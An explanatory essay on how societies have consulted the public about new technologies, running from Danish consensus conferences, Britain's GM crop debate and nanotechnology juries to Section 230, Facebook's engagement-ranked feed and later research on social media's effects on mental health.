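Denmark created the Danish Board of Technology in the mid-1980s to assess new technologies and encourage public discussion of them. Its best-known method, the consensus conference, came from the United States, where panels of medical experts met to agree on treatments. The Danish version used a panel of lay people, who heard from experts as witnesses.

The Board invited a random selection of adults to apply, then chose a panel, usually of 12 to 16 people (Perko, 2025), that varied in age, sex, education and occupation. Panel members spent two preparatory weekends learning about the subject and writing the questions for the conference. They also helped choose the experts. The Open University considers this control over the agenda critical to the method.

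The conference was public and typically lasted four days. The experts answered the panel's questions, and the panel then cross-examined them. Afterwards the panel members withdrew to write a joint report, which they read aloud on the last day. The experts could correct factual mistakes but not change the conclusions. The members were supposed to reach agreement through discussion, without voting or bargaining.

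A panel this small misses many opinions. If one person in ten holds a view, a random group of 14 has a 77% chance of including someone who holds it, compared with 98.5% for a group of 40. The method is better at exposing experts' assumptions. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, studied a May 2003 conference on environmental economics, where the lay panel made economists defend the values built into their methods. A specialist advisory panel might have taken those values for granted.

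The clearest effect on policy followed the first conference, held in 1987 on gene technology in industry and agriculture, after which parliament decided not to fund gene technology on animals in a national research programme. Sclove, who promoted the format in the United States, also credits the early conferences with Danish limits on genetic testing by employers and insurers, and on irradiating food other than dried spices. The laws came after the conferences, but this does not show that the conferences caused them. Danish politicians were already wary of biotechnology and had passed one of the first national laws on it in 1986, so the citizen panels may have given them a reason to do what many already wanted.

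Despite the Board's reputation abroad, the Danish government removed its public funding in the 2012 budget. It continued as a private non-profit foundation that relies on commissioned projects. At about the same time, Britain's embryo regulator, the HFEA, survived a plan to abolish it. If the HFEA had closed, some other body would still have had to license the clinics. The Danish Board was more vulnerable because nobody needed its permission to do anything, and the same had been true of OTA.

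### GM Nation?

Britain's debate on GM crops was much larger than any Danish conference, and open to everyone. By the late 1990s the "mad cow" crisis had damaged trust in official scientific advice, and campaigners were destroying crops in government field trials. The trials began in 1998 and tested how growing GM crops affected wildlife. In 2001 an advisory commission whose members held a range of views on GM crops recommended a national debate before any commercial planting. The government agreed, and commissioned separate reviews of the science and the economics.

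An independent steering board ran GM Nation?, as it called the debate. In November 2002 it held nine small workshops, eight of them with members of the public, to find out how people thought about GM. The main debate lasted from 3 June to 18 July 2003. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, by the official evaluators Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), describes six national meetings with about 1,000 participants in total, some 40 regional meetings, and an estimated 600 or more local ones. About 20,000 people attended, and anyone could fill in a feedback form on paper or online.

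The board received 36,557 forms, and most respondents were hostile to GM. Extracts from the official report in GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003) show that 8% of respondents were happy to eat GM food. In a random sample of the written answers, 54% opposed ever growing GM crops in Britain, and 2% accepted them whatever the circumstances.

The organisers expected committed people to dominate the open debate, so they also recruited ten closed groups, which they called "narrow but deep". The groups had 77 members in all, chosen to reflect the population, and according to the Open University they excluded people with significant prior involvement in the controversy. Each group met twice, and in the two weeks between meetings members researched the subject themselves and kept diaries.

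As a second check, the evaluators commissioned a survey using attitude questions from the feedback form. The polling company interviewed a nationally representative sample of 1,363 people at home between 19 July and 12 September 2003. Ipsos' *GM Food* gives the results, which can be compared with those from the forms.

| Share who agreed | Feedback forms | Representative survey |
|---|---|---|
| Too little is known about the long-term health effects | 93% | 85% |
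| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| They could benefit consumers (on the forms, through cheaper food) | 14% | 45% |
| They could benefit the environment (on the forms, through less use of chemicals) | 14% | 44% |

The two groups nearly agreed about the risks but differed widely about the benefits. In the survey, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, concluded that British opinion was fragmented, with much ambivalence alongside outright opposition. People with mixed feelings have less reason to spend an evening at a meeting or fill in a form about GM crops.

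### Why 36,557 forms were less accurate than 1,363 interviews

Self-selection bias arises when the people who choose to respond differ from those who do not. Suppose a share p of the public agrees with a statement. Let a be the chance that someone who agrees will return a form, and b the chance for everyone else. The share of forms that agree will then be, on average:

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The total number of forms does not appear in this expression, so collecting more forms cannot remove the bias. The result reduces to p only if a equals b.

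The survey and the forms together give a rough estimate of how unequal a and b were. For the statement about developing countries, p was 56% and the forms gave 13%, so b must have been about 8.5 times a, meaning that people who did not see this benefit were about 8.5 times as likely to fill in a form as people who did. For the statement about health, the imbalance was in the opposite direction and much smaller, as people who agreed that too little was known were about 2.3 times as likely to respond as those who did not. The bias therefore varied from question to question, so subtracting a fixed amount from every result could not have corrected it.

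This calculation assumes that the debate changed few minds. The forms support this, since nearly three quarters of respondents said their views had stayed the same and only 4% said they had changed a lot.

If the forms had come from a simple random sample, the usual margin of error would have been about half a percentage point. On developing countries they were 43 points away from the survey. The survey's own margin, by the same formula, was just under three points. (It used quotas, so this is only approximate.)

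Weighting the responses to match the population by age and sex would not have helped much. People aged 35 to 64 sent in 60% of the forms but made up 39% of the population, and women were slightly over-represented. But 58% of women rejected GM crops under any circumstances, against 54% of all respondents, so correcting the proportion of women would barely have changed the overall figure. Respondents differed from other people of the same age and sex mainly in how strongly they felt about GM crops.

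The steering board checked for bias mostly by comparing groups of people who had chosen to return a form, which could not show how respondents differed from the millions who had not. It found that people who had been to earlier meetings on GM crops answered much like those who had not, and that people who had received a form from someone else answered like everyone else. The board also looked for an organised campaign and found little sign of one, with three identical lists of questions in a sample of 200 written answers. Industry representatives suspected orchestration, but thousands of people acting independently could have produced the same bias.

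### What the closed groups added

Members of the "narrow but deep" groups began with less fixed opinions than people in the open debate, and were more willing to accept that GM crops might bring some benefits. After two weeks they were more worried about the risks, and more convinced that nobody knew enough about the long-term effects on health. The steering board took this as evidence that people become more opposed to GM crops as they learn more about them.

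This evidence is modest because it comes from only 77 people, with no comparison group that did no research. But a general swing in opinion is unlikely to explain the result, because national opposition to GM food fell during 2003, from 56% in February to 46% in June and 36% in the survey after the debate. The closed groups seem to have reacted to what they read and discussed. It is harder to know whether they learned the facts or absorbed the tone of the newspapers, because members could collect information from anywhere and did not question experts the way a Danish panel did.

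The forms suggested that most people had already rejected GM crops, while the closed groups suggested that undecided people would want much better evidence before accepting them. A minister who trusted only the forms would have overestimated the opposition. Using the survey to dismiss the whole debate would have meant overlooking how opinion might develop once the crops were in the news.

The evaluators found that participants enjoyed the national meetings and generally thought them fair. The evaluators criticised the unrepresentative turnout, the shortage of time and money, and the lack of clear aims. They received the board's list of objectives only after the first workshop had taken place. Malcolm Grant, who chaired the board, later told the Open University that the debate had run "on empty the whole time".

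### Informing a decision or legitimising one

Many participants suspected that the government had already made up its mind. According to FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003), the official report recorded a belief that the debate was "only a camouflage" and that ministers would ignore its results. The government had promised to take public views into account but had not promised to follow them, and had said that the debate was not a referendum.

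In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, approved one variety of GM maize in principle, with restrictions on how farmers could use weedkiller on it. She opposed the GM beet and oilseed rape that the government had also tested. The field trials had found less wildlife among the GM beet and rape than among ordinary varieties, and more among the GM maize. Bayer, the company behind the maize, withdrew it three weeks later, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

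People who had opposed GM crops on the forms thus got most of what they wanted, but Rowe and colleagues judged the debate's influence minor and found no clear input from it in the policy that followed. Public opinion may have had more effect through supermarkets, which had already told the government that they saw no market for GM food.

Singh warns in *The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement* that consultation after a technology has reached the market can create an illusion of public consent. The British debate was a poor way to create such an illusion, because an independent board gave campaigners a national platform and published a hostile report. The debate made approval harder to justify politically, though it did not determine the decision.

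Levidow (2022) makes a more convincing criticism. He reviews public involvement in assessing agricultural biotechnology and finds that it has helped hold governments to account for their regulatory criteria, but not for their choices about which innovations to pursue. Britain's decision fits this description. Ministers asked whether each crop would harm wildlife more than the ordinary variety did, but not what kind of farming the country wanted, although many people had written about that on their forms.

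The timing partly explains this. By 2003 companies had developed the seeds and the government had spent years testing them, so the remaining choice was largely whether to approve particular crops. But the debate also closed too early, in July, so participants had to judge the crops without the field trial results, which came out in October and were the main evidence ministers later used. A three-month delay would have fixed that problem and done little harm.

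### Nanotechnology before there were products

British researchers and officials concluded that the public should have a say sooner. They called this "upstream" engagement, meaning discussion before most of the research and development is done and before people have settled opinions. Nanotechnology, which works with materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, was the obvious candidate. In 2004 a report by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering gave the idea official backing. *Moving engagement “upstream”?* (Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, 2007) later examined the report's effects through interviews with 24 people involved in the nanotechnology debate.

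NanoJury UK, a citizens' jury that met in 2005, put the idea into practice. Its members first discussed young people and social exclusion, a subject they had chosen themselves, and then nanotechnology, which the funders and organisers had chosen. Singh found that the discussion of nanotechnology was cut off from the members' everyday experience. The same people took part in both discussions, so a lack of ability or interest in public affairs cannot explain the difficulty. But who chose the subject may also have mattered, since people may engage better with a question of their own.

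Other projects had similar trouble. *Democratic technologies?*, by Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, reviewed several British attempts to involve the public in nanotechnology. According to the Foresight Institute's *Does public engagement in nanotechnology work?*, the physicist Richard Jones wrote in the review's foreword that the subject's uncertain nature had sometimes made discussions hard to focus. In research for the 2004 report, participants were enthusiastic about possible benefits to their lives and uneasy about interfering with the building blocks of nature, according to Pidgeon (2004). These attitudes would give a regulator little help in deciding whether to allow a particular sunscreen.

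This is the Collingridge dilemma as the public faces it, and holding the same kind of meeting earlier does not solve it. *Opening up nanotechnology dialogue with the publics*, which draws on NanoJury UK, argues that early engagement needs different questions. People cannot assess the side effects of a product that does not exist, but they can discuss what public money should pay for, who should own the results and what evidence a company should have to produce before selling anything. Levidow found that the debates on GM crops left out these choices.

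Lord Taverne, who chaired the pressure group Sense about Science, attacked the demand for upstream engagement in a letter to *Nature* in 2004. An openDemocracy article counts him among those who think the public is too ignorant to contribute. The Cambridge board is good evidence against that view, at least for lay people who have enough time and can question experts. The openDemocracy article also raises a more practical problem, that what people say early on may become outdated as a technology develops. A government that consults the public before products exist therefore has to pay for another consultation once they do.

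## How social media spread before any public decision, 1996 to 2016

American companies released social networks without consulting the public, at a time when British officials were working out how to consult people about nanotechnology before there were products. MySpace opened in 2003, Facebook in 2004 and Twitter in 2006. Congress had settled the main legal question, whether such sites were liable for what their users posted, in a 1996 law written with online bulletin boards in mind. The companies themselves made nearly all the later decisions.

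### Section 230

In the 1990s American courts disagreed about whether an online service was responsible for what its customers wrote. A newspaper that prints a libel is as liable as the author, but a bookshop or newsstand is liable only if it knew of the libel or had reason to know. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, which did not edit its forums, like a newsstand. In 1995 a New York court treated its rival Prodigy like a newspaper, because Prodigy used software and moderators to remove offensive messages. A company that moderated its forums therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that did nothing.

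Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wanted to reverse the Prodigy decision, and their amendment became Section 230 of the Communications Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) describes the law's two main protections. An online service may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, and it is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. Cox told the House that the amendment would also establish a national policy against federal regulation of online content. Services can still be liable for breaking federal criminal or copyright law, according to *Overview of Section 230* (2021) from ITIF, a technology policy think tank.

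The courts soon widened the law. In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone used an America Online (AOL) bulletin board to advertise T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack. The advertisement told buyers to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. Zeran ran a business from home, so he could not change the number. AOL promised to remove the message, but more appeared, and by the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

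Zeran sued AOL, arguing that Section 230 mentioned only publishers, so a service that knew about a libel could still be liable as a distributor, like a newsstand. Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997), in *Zeran v. America Online*, rejected this argument, reasoning that a distributor is one type of publisher. He added that, in practice, if every complaint created a legal risk, a service with millions of messages would find it safest to delete whatever anyone complained about. It would also have a reason not to screen its boards, since screening would make it aware of more possible libels.

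These were reasonable worries, but Congress had not clearly decided the point. *Zeran v. AOL*, a critique of the decision on the legal website FindLaw, argues that the court found a broad free-speech purpose in a provision meant to encourage screening. In 2020 Justice Clarence Thomas doubted that Section 230 ruled out distributor liability. By then the other federal appeals courts had largely followed the Zeran decision, and some had extended it well beyond libel. In 2008 one of these courts rejected a claim that MySpace had negligently failed to adopt basic safety measures to keep sexual predators from contacting children. The judges considered the claim another way of blaming MySpace for publishing its users' messages.

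Section 230 was an early decision by an elected legislature, but legislators knew very little about what it would cover. Wilkinson's opinion put the number of internet users at about 40 million worldwide, and social networks in their later form did not exist. The broad reading also made the courts less able to correct early mistakes, because judges disposed of almost all federal Section 230 cases before trial.

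### News Feed, the Like button and mobile advertising

In September 2006, Facebook introduced News Feed, which collected friends' updates on each user's home page. Until then, users had to visit their friends' pages one by one to see what was new. Many users felt exposed, because their friends could now see at a glance whom they had contacted and what they had changed on their profiles. Time reported that week that more than 745,000 people had joined a protest group within about three days. Facebook then had 9.5 million users, according to the International Business Times, so about one in thirteen had joined.

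Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, apologised and added privacy controls but kept News Feed. Membership had kept rising every day during the protest. According to Fortune (2016), the team behind the feature later recalled that about 10% of users had threatened to leave or boycott the site. It is hard to tell how strongly users opposed News Feed, since joining a protest group took less than a minute, and many may have come to like the feature. A writer for Fortune (2010) reacted to a later Facebook feature first with "Creepy!" and then with "Cool!", and thought people typically reacted this way to new ways to communicate.

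In February 2009 Facebook introduced the Like button, which let users approve of a post with one click and gave the company a simple record of what they enjoyed. Later that year Facebook made a selection of popular posts the default view and moved the newest posts to a separate page. By 2010 it was using a formula called EdgeRank, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The formula gave priority to posts from people the user seemed close to, to types of post that engineers expected to be popular, such as photos, and to newer posts. Engineers set the formula's values by hand, but Facebook soon switched to machine learning.

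Facebook could hardly avoid selecting which posts to show. In 2013 one of its managers explained that a typical user could have seen 1,500 posts a day and that the site picked about 300, according to Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?*. But the company could choose what to select for, and advertising gave it a strong reason to favor posts that kept people scrolling. When it sold shares to the public in May 2012, it earned very little from phones, whose screens had no room for a column of advertisements beside the feed. It began placing advertisements among the posts instead, which meant it could show more of them the further a user scrolled. By the end of 2013, more than half its advertising revenue came from phones.

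### How engagement ranking works

Engagement means what a user does in response to a post, such as clicking, liking, commenting or watching. A ranking system estimates the chance of each action, mainly from how similar users responded to similar posts. It multiplies each chance by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results to get the post's score, and puts the posts with the highest scores first.

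Suppose a company's system has to rank two posts for one user, and it gives a like 1 point, a comment 10 and a reshare 20. The numbers here are invented.

| Action | Weight | Chance for a friend's holiday photo | Chance for an angry post about a local politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 8% |
| Comment | 10 | 2% | 6% |
| Reshare | 20 | 0.5% | 2% |
| **Score** | | **0.60** | **1.08** |

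The photo scores 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.60, and the angry post scores 0.08 + 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.08. The angry post therefore ranks first, although the user is nearly four times as likely to like the photo. If every action had a weight of 1, the photo would rank first, with 0.325 to the angry post's 0.16. Deciding that comments and reshares are worth much more than likes is enough to put the angry post first, even if nobody at the company favours anger.

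Social media companies chose how to rank what users saw. According to the Californian television station KEYT, Facebook's scale for early 2018 gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a reply to an event invitation 15. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, which filled the site with misleading and sexualised preview images. It then switched to how long users were expected to watch. Twitter and Instagram introduced ranked feeds in 2016. Later studies tried to measure how such feeds affected users and politics.

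Narayanan argues that companies chose engagement because it gives them feedback on every post, whereas they cannot easily trace one post's effect on a user's long-term satisfaction, let alone on society. A company can test a new formula on some users and compare them with the rest. But if the formula damages public debate, the damage affects both groups, and the comparison will not detect it. Even a well-meaning company could therefore miss the effects that the public would most want to discuss.

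Companies described the general method at technical conferences, but the public knew much less about the weights. In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula, as Narayanan pointed out in another article for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

### Facebook's user votes

Facebook once gave its users a formal say in its policies. In February 2009 it changed its terms of service, then withdrew the new terms after some 150,000 users joined a group opposing them. It then announced that users could comment and vote on future policies. Under the published plan, a vote would bind the company only if more than 30% of active users took part (Facebook, 2009).

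Later Facebook votes also required a minimum number of comments on a proposal. By 2012 the minimum was 7,000, according to *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012) by EPIC, an American privacy group. Europe v. Facebook, an Austrian-led campaign, generated 30,000 comments on the German version of one proposal.

| Vote | Users | Votes | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 200 million | More than 600,000 | About 0.3% | 74% for the new terms |
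| June 2012 | More than 900 million | 342,632 | Under 0.04% | 87% for keeping the old policies |
| December 2012 | More than 1 billion | 668,872 | Under 0.07% | 88% for keeping the old policies |

Facebook adopted the new policies after every user vote. In 2009 the majority had supported them, as ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009) reports, but in 2012 Facebook went against the majority twice. The December proposals included abolishing the votes, according to *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). To block this, opponents would have needed about 300 million people to take part, more than twice as many as had voted in the US presidential election a month earlier.

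Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice-president, defended the decision in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012). He wrote that the company had told users about the vote by email and in their news feeds, and that their comments had been more useful than the vote, leading to clearer wording on privacy and on data sharing with affiliated companies. The low turnout did not show that everyone else agreed with Facebook, though the 88% is no better a measure of general opinion than the forms in Britain's GM debate, because people who bothered to vote on a long legal document were probably unusual. A random sample of a few thousand users, with time to study the proposals, would have been much more informative than either the result or the turnout. Meta, as the company is now called, later recruited samples of people for its forums on AI.

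Users could vote on the rules for their data but not on how News Feed ranked posts, because Facebook's plan stated that the company would continue to make product decisions itself. During the first vote, a redesign of the home page was drawing sharp criticism, and InternetNews pointed out that users had no vote on it.

### The emotional contagion experiment

In June 2014 the public learned that Facebook had tested whether it could affect users' moods. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported an experiment on 689,003 users over a week in January 2012. Facebook showed some users fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words. People who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words and more negative ones in their own posts, and people who saw fewer negative posts did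 the opposite. The changes were tiny, about one word in a thousand.

The researchers said users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. The journal then published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, citing questions about informed consent and whether users had a chance to opt out. Few people would think that ticking a box at registration meant agreeing to take part in a psychological experiment. Still, there was little evidence of harm, and companies routinely test changes on some users without publishing anything.

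Facebook drew far more criticism for publishing this experiment than companies did for the many they kept private. This gave companies a reason to publish less, and they may have done so. Nine years later, Narayanan knew of only two published studies by major platforms on the effects of their own algorithms.

### Network effects and lock-in

Opponents of the experiment soon started a petition for people to stay off Facebook for 99 days. Lorenzetti (2014), in *Why Facebook will endure even when it enrages its users*, noted that a similar petition followed every privacy breach. Facebook kept growing, and by the end of 2016 it had 1.86 billion users, up from a million at the end of 2004.

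Network effects help explain why angry users stayed. A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Suppose someone has 100 friends on a social network, and each friend adds 1 unit to its value. A new network has better privacy, worth 20 units, but no users yet. This person would gain 20 units if everyone moved, but would give up 100 units for 20 by moving alone. If each friend uses only one network, the two networks are equally valuable once 40 friends have moved, because each is then worth 60 units. Moving makes sense only after more than 40 have gone. Every friend faces the same calculation, so they may all stay even though they would all prefer to move together.

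This makes continued use weak evidence of consent, but it does not prove that users were trapped. People can belong to several networks at once, which makes it easier to try a new one. MySpace was the largest social network in the United States in 2006 but lost most of its users within a few years. Facebook evidently saw new rivals as a threat, since it bought Instagram for about $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014.

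Lock-in was probably stronger for the business model than for any one company, so competition could replace the leading firm without giving the public a different kind of feed. Advertisers, publishers and musicians came to depend on feeds that ranked posts by engagement. TikTok later took users from Facebook with a feed that relied even more on predicted engagement and less on friends.

### Optimism and the 2011 consent order

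For much of this period, democratic governments saw social media as an ally. In spring 2006, activists used MySpace to help organise immigration rallies that drew more than 2 million people across the United States. In 2009, during protests in Iran, the US State Department asked Twitter to postpone maintenance so that Iranians could keep using it. Wael Ghonim, a Google employee, ran a Facebook page that helped start the Egyptian uprising of January 2011, and the government responded by cutting off most of the country's internet. After that, many people associated regulating social media with dictatorship.

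American regulators did intervene over privacy. After complaints from EPIC and other groups, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then made some of it public. A settlement announced in November 2011 imposed no fine but required Facebook to get users' clear consent before overriding their privacy settings and to submit to outside privacy audits every two years for twenty years.

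The FTC could act because it accused Facebook of deceiving people, and Section 230 usually does not cover a company's own conduct. The focus on deception was also the order's main limitation. The order held Facebook to its promises about data but did not cover subjects on which the company had promised nothing, such as how it ranked posts. The FTC had no general power to license a social network before release, the way the Food and Drug Administration can with a medical test.

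### The case for having left the industry alone

Leaving the industry alone brought large benefits. In the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Section 230*, Cox argues that without the law, people could have sued Yelp over a customer's complaint about a restaurant, or TripAdvisor over a bad hotel review. The argument is sound, though Cox wrote the law and could be expected to defend it. Small websites could not have afforded to check every contribution or fight every lawsuit. Even Narayanan, a critic of engagement ranking, credits algorithmic feeds with helping unknown musicians find an audience and connecting people who share unusual interests.

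An early public decision might also have been bad. In 1996 Congress worried mainly about indecency, and the Supreme Court struck down its main restrictions the next year for violating free speech. In 2006 Facebook users were upset that News Feed showed their friends too much. A citizens' panel that autumn might well have recommended banning it, and would probably have overlooked engagement ranking, which Facebook had not yet developed.

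This argument is much stronger for protecting websites that host other people's words than for leaving every later design choice to the companies. Even for hosting, rules other than broad immunity were workable. Since 1998 American copyright law has generally required websites to remove infringing material after a proper complaint if they want protection from damages. A European directive of 2000 protected hosts only if they acted promptly once they knew of illegal content. Both rules led companies to remove some lawful material, as Wilkinson had predicted, but YouTube and Facebook grew very large under them. It is less certain that the two companies would have started as easily if the United States had applied such a rule to all content.

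Governments also had options that required little foresight. They could have made large platforms disclose their ranking weights, report major experiments and give independent researchers access to data, while leaving the companies free to design their products. Collingridge would have seen these rules as ways to discover mistakes sooner, and governments could easily have dropped them if the worries had proved unfounded.

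## What research found about the harms of social media, 2014 to 2026

Social media is a good cautionary tale only if it did serious harm and someone could have discovered that harm in time. In 2014 there was little evidence of either. Even Facebook's emotional contagion experiment could not show whether the site was making people unhappy. Since then, researchers have run much better experiments on mental health and politics. They have also measured how many users of a platform would prefer that it did not exist.

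### Paying people to quit

Surveys had long found that heavy users of social media tend to be more depressed than light users, but a survey cannot easily separate cause from effect. Someone whose relationship has just ended may feel worse and also have more free evenings to spend online. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly choosing who stops using a site, so the people who stop are, on average, like those who keep using it.

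In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for a month before the 2018 midterm elections, and participants who did so reported feeling better. The main sample included only people willing to deactivate for $102, so it left out those who valued Facebook most.

Before the 2020 presidential election, two of the same economists helped lead an experiment about twenty times as large. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a randomly chosen 27% $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The others got $25 to stay off for the first week only, so everyone knew they were in a study about quitting. Meta employees worked on the research, but the outside academics had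 the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

Afterwards, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the previous four weeks. The researchers reported the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how far people's scores typically lie from the average. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people up by about two places.

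| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Six weeks off Instagram instead of one | 0.041 |
| Six weeks off Facebook instead of one | 0.060 |
| Effect of an average psychological intervention | 0.27 |
| Decline in young people's emotional state, 2008 to 2022 (on a different index) | 0.37 |

The Instagram result may be due to chance, since it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the 61 outcomes they had tested. App data also showed that people who left Instagram replaced all their Instagram time with time on other phone apps. The experiment therefore compared Instagram with other apps, so it is weak evidence about the effect of spending less time on a phone.

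Smaller trials have found larger effects. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten trials with 1,491 participants. Even after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, cutting down on social media reduced depression by 0.25 standard deviations, about four times the Facebook effect. One possible reason is that giving up a single app changes less than cutting down on social media in general. But people in such trials also know what they have given up, and may report the improvement they expect.

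### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

In all these experiments, individuals left a network that their friends still used. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, studied what happened when whole communities gained access to one. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006. The economists worked out when it reached each of 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, and matched the dates to more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey that ran from 2000 to 2008.

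Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes at colleges that had Facebook with changes at colleges that didn't yet have it. Suppose the share of depressed students rises from 20% to 24% at a college that gets Facebook, and from 18% to 21% at one that doesn't have it yet (invented figures). The second college's three-point rise suggests how much depression would have risen at the first without Facebook, so the estimated effect of Facebook is the remaining point. This works only if the two colleges would otherwise have changed at the same rate. The colleges that got Facebook first were more selective and their students already had worse mental health, so the economists checked whether trends differed between colleges. They also repeated the analysis, leaving out a different group of colleges each time, and the result held.

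After Facebook arrived at their colleges, students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. On a standard depression questionnaire, this would mean a rise from 25 to 27 in every hundred students with depression. Students who lived off campus, poorer students, and those outside fraternities and sororities were among the worst affected. The economists who did the study think Facebook made it easier for students to compare their own lives unfavourably with other people's.

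*thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, counts this study among the few in the field that may support causal conclusions. The study's main limitation is that Facebook had no News Feed when the colleges joined, so it cannot measure the effect of a modern feed. Some of the harm therefore seems to predate engagement ranking, and rules on ranking alone would not have prevented it.

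### Jonathan Haidt and the critics

The fiercest dispute is about adolescents. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* that social media seriously endangers them. In a newer essay, *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that social media is not safe for adolescents now and that its spread in the early 2010s caused much of the later rise in mental illness. They say they are arguing for the prosecution.

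Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who denies that some direct harms are very common. In an internal survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users, 13% of those aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. In 2022 Snapchat received about 10,000 reports a month of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images). Haidt and Rausch's own totals are less reliable. They apply the 13% to all 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 who use any platform and get 5.7 million victims a week. But 13% of 39 million is 5.1 million, and the 13% figure covers only Instagram users aged 13 to 15.

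The dispute is mainly about depression and anxiety. The psychologist Candice Odgers wrote in *Nature* that when studies find a link over time, the link suggests that young people who already have problems use social media more, or use it differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies Odgers cited do not show this, and that recent studies more often find that heavy use comes before depression. Another critic, Amy Orben of Cambridge, has argued that the links in large surveys are very small.

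Researchers disagree partly about how to describe the numbers. A review of 226 studies found a correlation of 0.13 between social media use and depression, which means the two measures share less than 2% of their variation (the square of the correlation). In a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who used social media for at least five hours a day were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who used it for less than one. These findings can both be true, because most depression has other causes even if heavy users run twice the risk.

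Neither figure establishes a cause. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual survey methods to their data from the 2020 election, the results differed from those of the experiment in unpredictable directions. Both Haidt and the critics should therefore put less weight on surveys.

Haidt and Rausch make a better argument, that a small average gain in wellbeing can lift a large share of depressed people out of the range that suggests depression. They use a wellbeing scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve, 7.7% of people score below 41. In a review of 32 trials, cutting down on social media raised wellbeing by 0.22 standard deviations. If everyone gained that much, the share below 41 would fall to 5.0%, a drop of about a third. But this assumes that the unhappiest people would gain as much as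 everyone else and that the effect would last. The largest experiment found a gain of 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook, which would lower the share only to 6.8%, though this comparison is rough because the experiment used a different scale.

They also ask readers to judge the evidence as a civil court would, by whether harm is more likely than not. They argue that wrongly restricting social media would mainly make children wait until 16 for an account, while wrongly allowing it would harm millions. This reasoning is close to the precautionary principle. Waiting would have some drawbacks, since 74% of American teenagers in one survey said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives. The argument is still persuasive for younger adolescents, because the direct harms alone are so common.

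The claim about historical trends has less support. Their essay is a chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, and the report's editors, Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026), raise the main difficulty in its *Executive summary*. Young people in North America and Western Europe are much less happy than they were 15 years ago, but elsewhere their happiness has not fallen relative to adults', although social media is just as common. The Happier Lives Institute (2026) adds that greater use of social media in the United States than in Britain explains only a small part of the difference between the two countries. Social media may have done more damage in some societies than in others, but if so, its spread alone cannot explain the fall in happiness.

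Studies of high-speed internet provide some support for Haidt and Rausch. Researchers in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States found that mental health worsened as faster connections spread, especially among young people. But faster connections also brought games and video, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of social media.

A neutral summary of the research is hard for governments to find. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health. The reports relied on similar types of research, but less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

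### Meta's internal research

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released thousands of the company's internal documents. In one internal study, according to Haidt and Rausch, a third of teenage girls said Instagram made their body image problems worse, while 22% said it improved their body image. Another survey covered 50,590 Instagram users in ten countries. In that survey, 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of all users.

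Meta had asked teenagers about harm from Instagram and received worrying answers, which the public learned about from a whistleblower. These answers are weaker evidence of harm than the experiments, because people cannot reliably tell how they would have felt without Instagram, but they are strong evidence of what the company knew.

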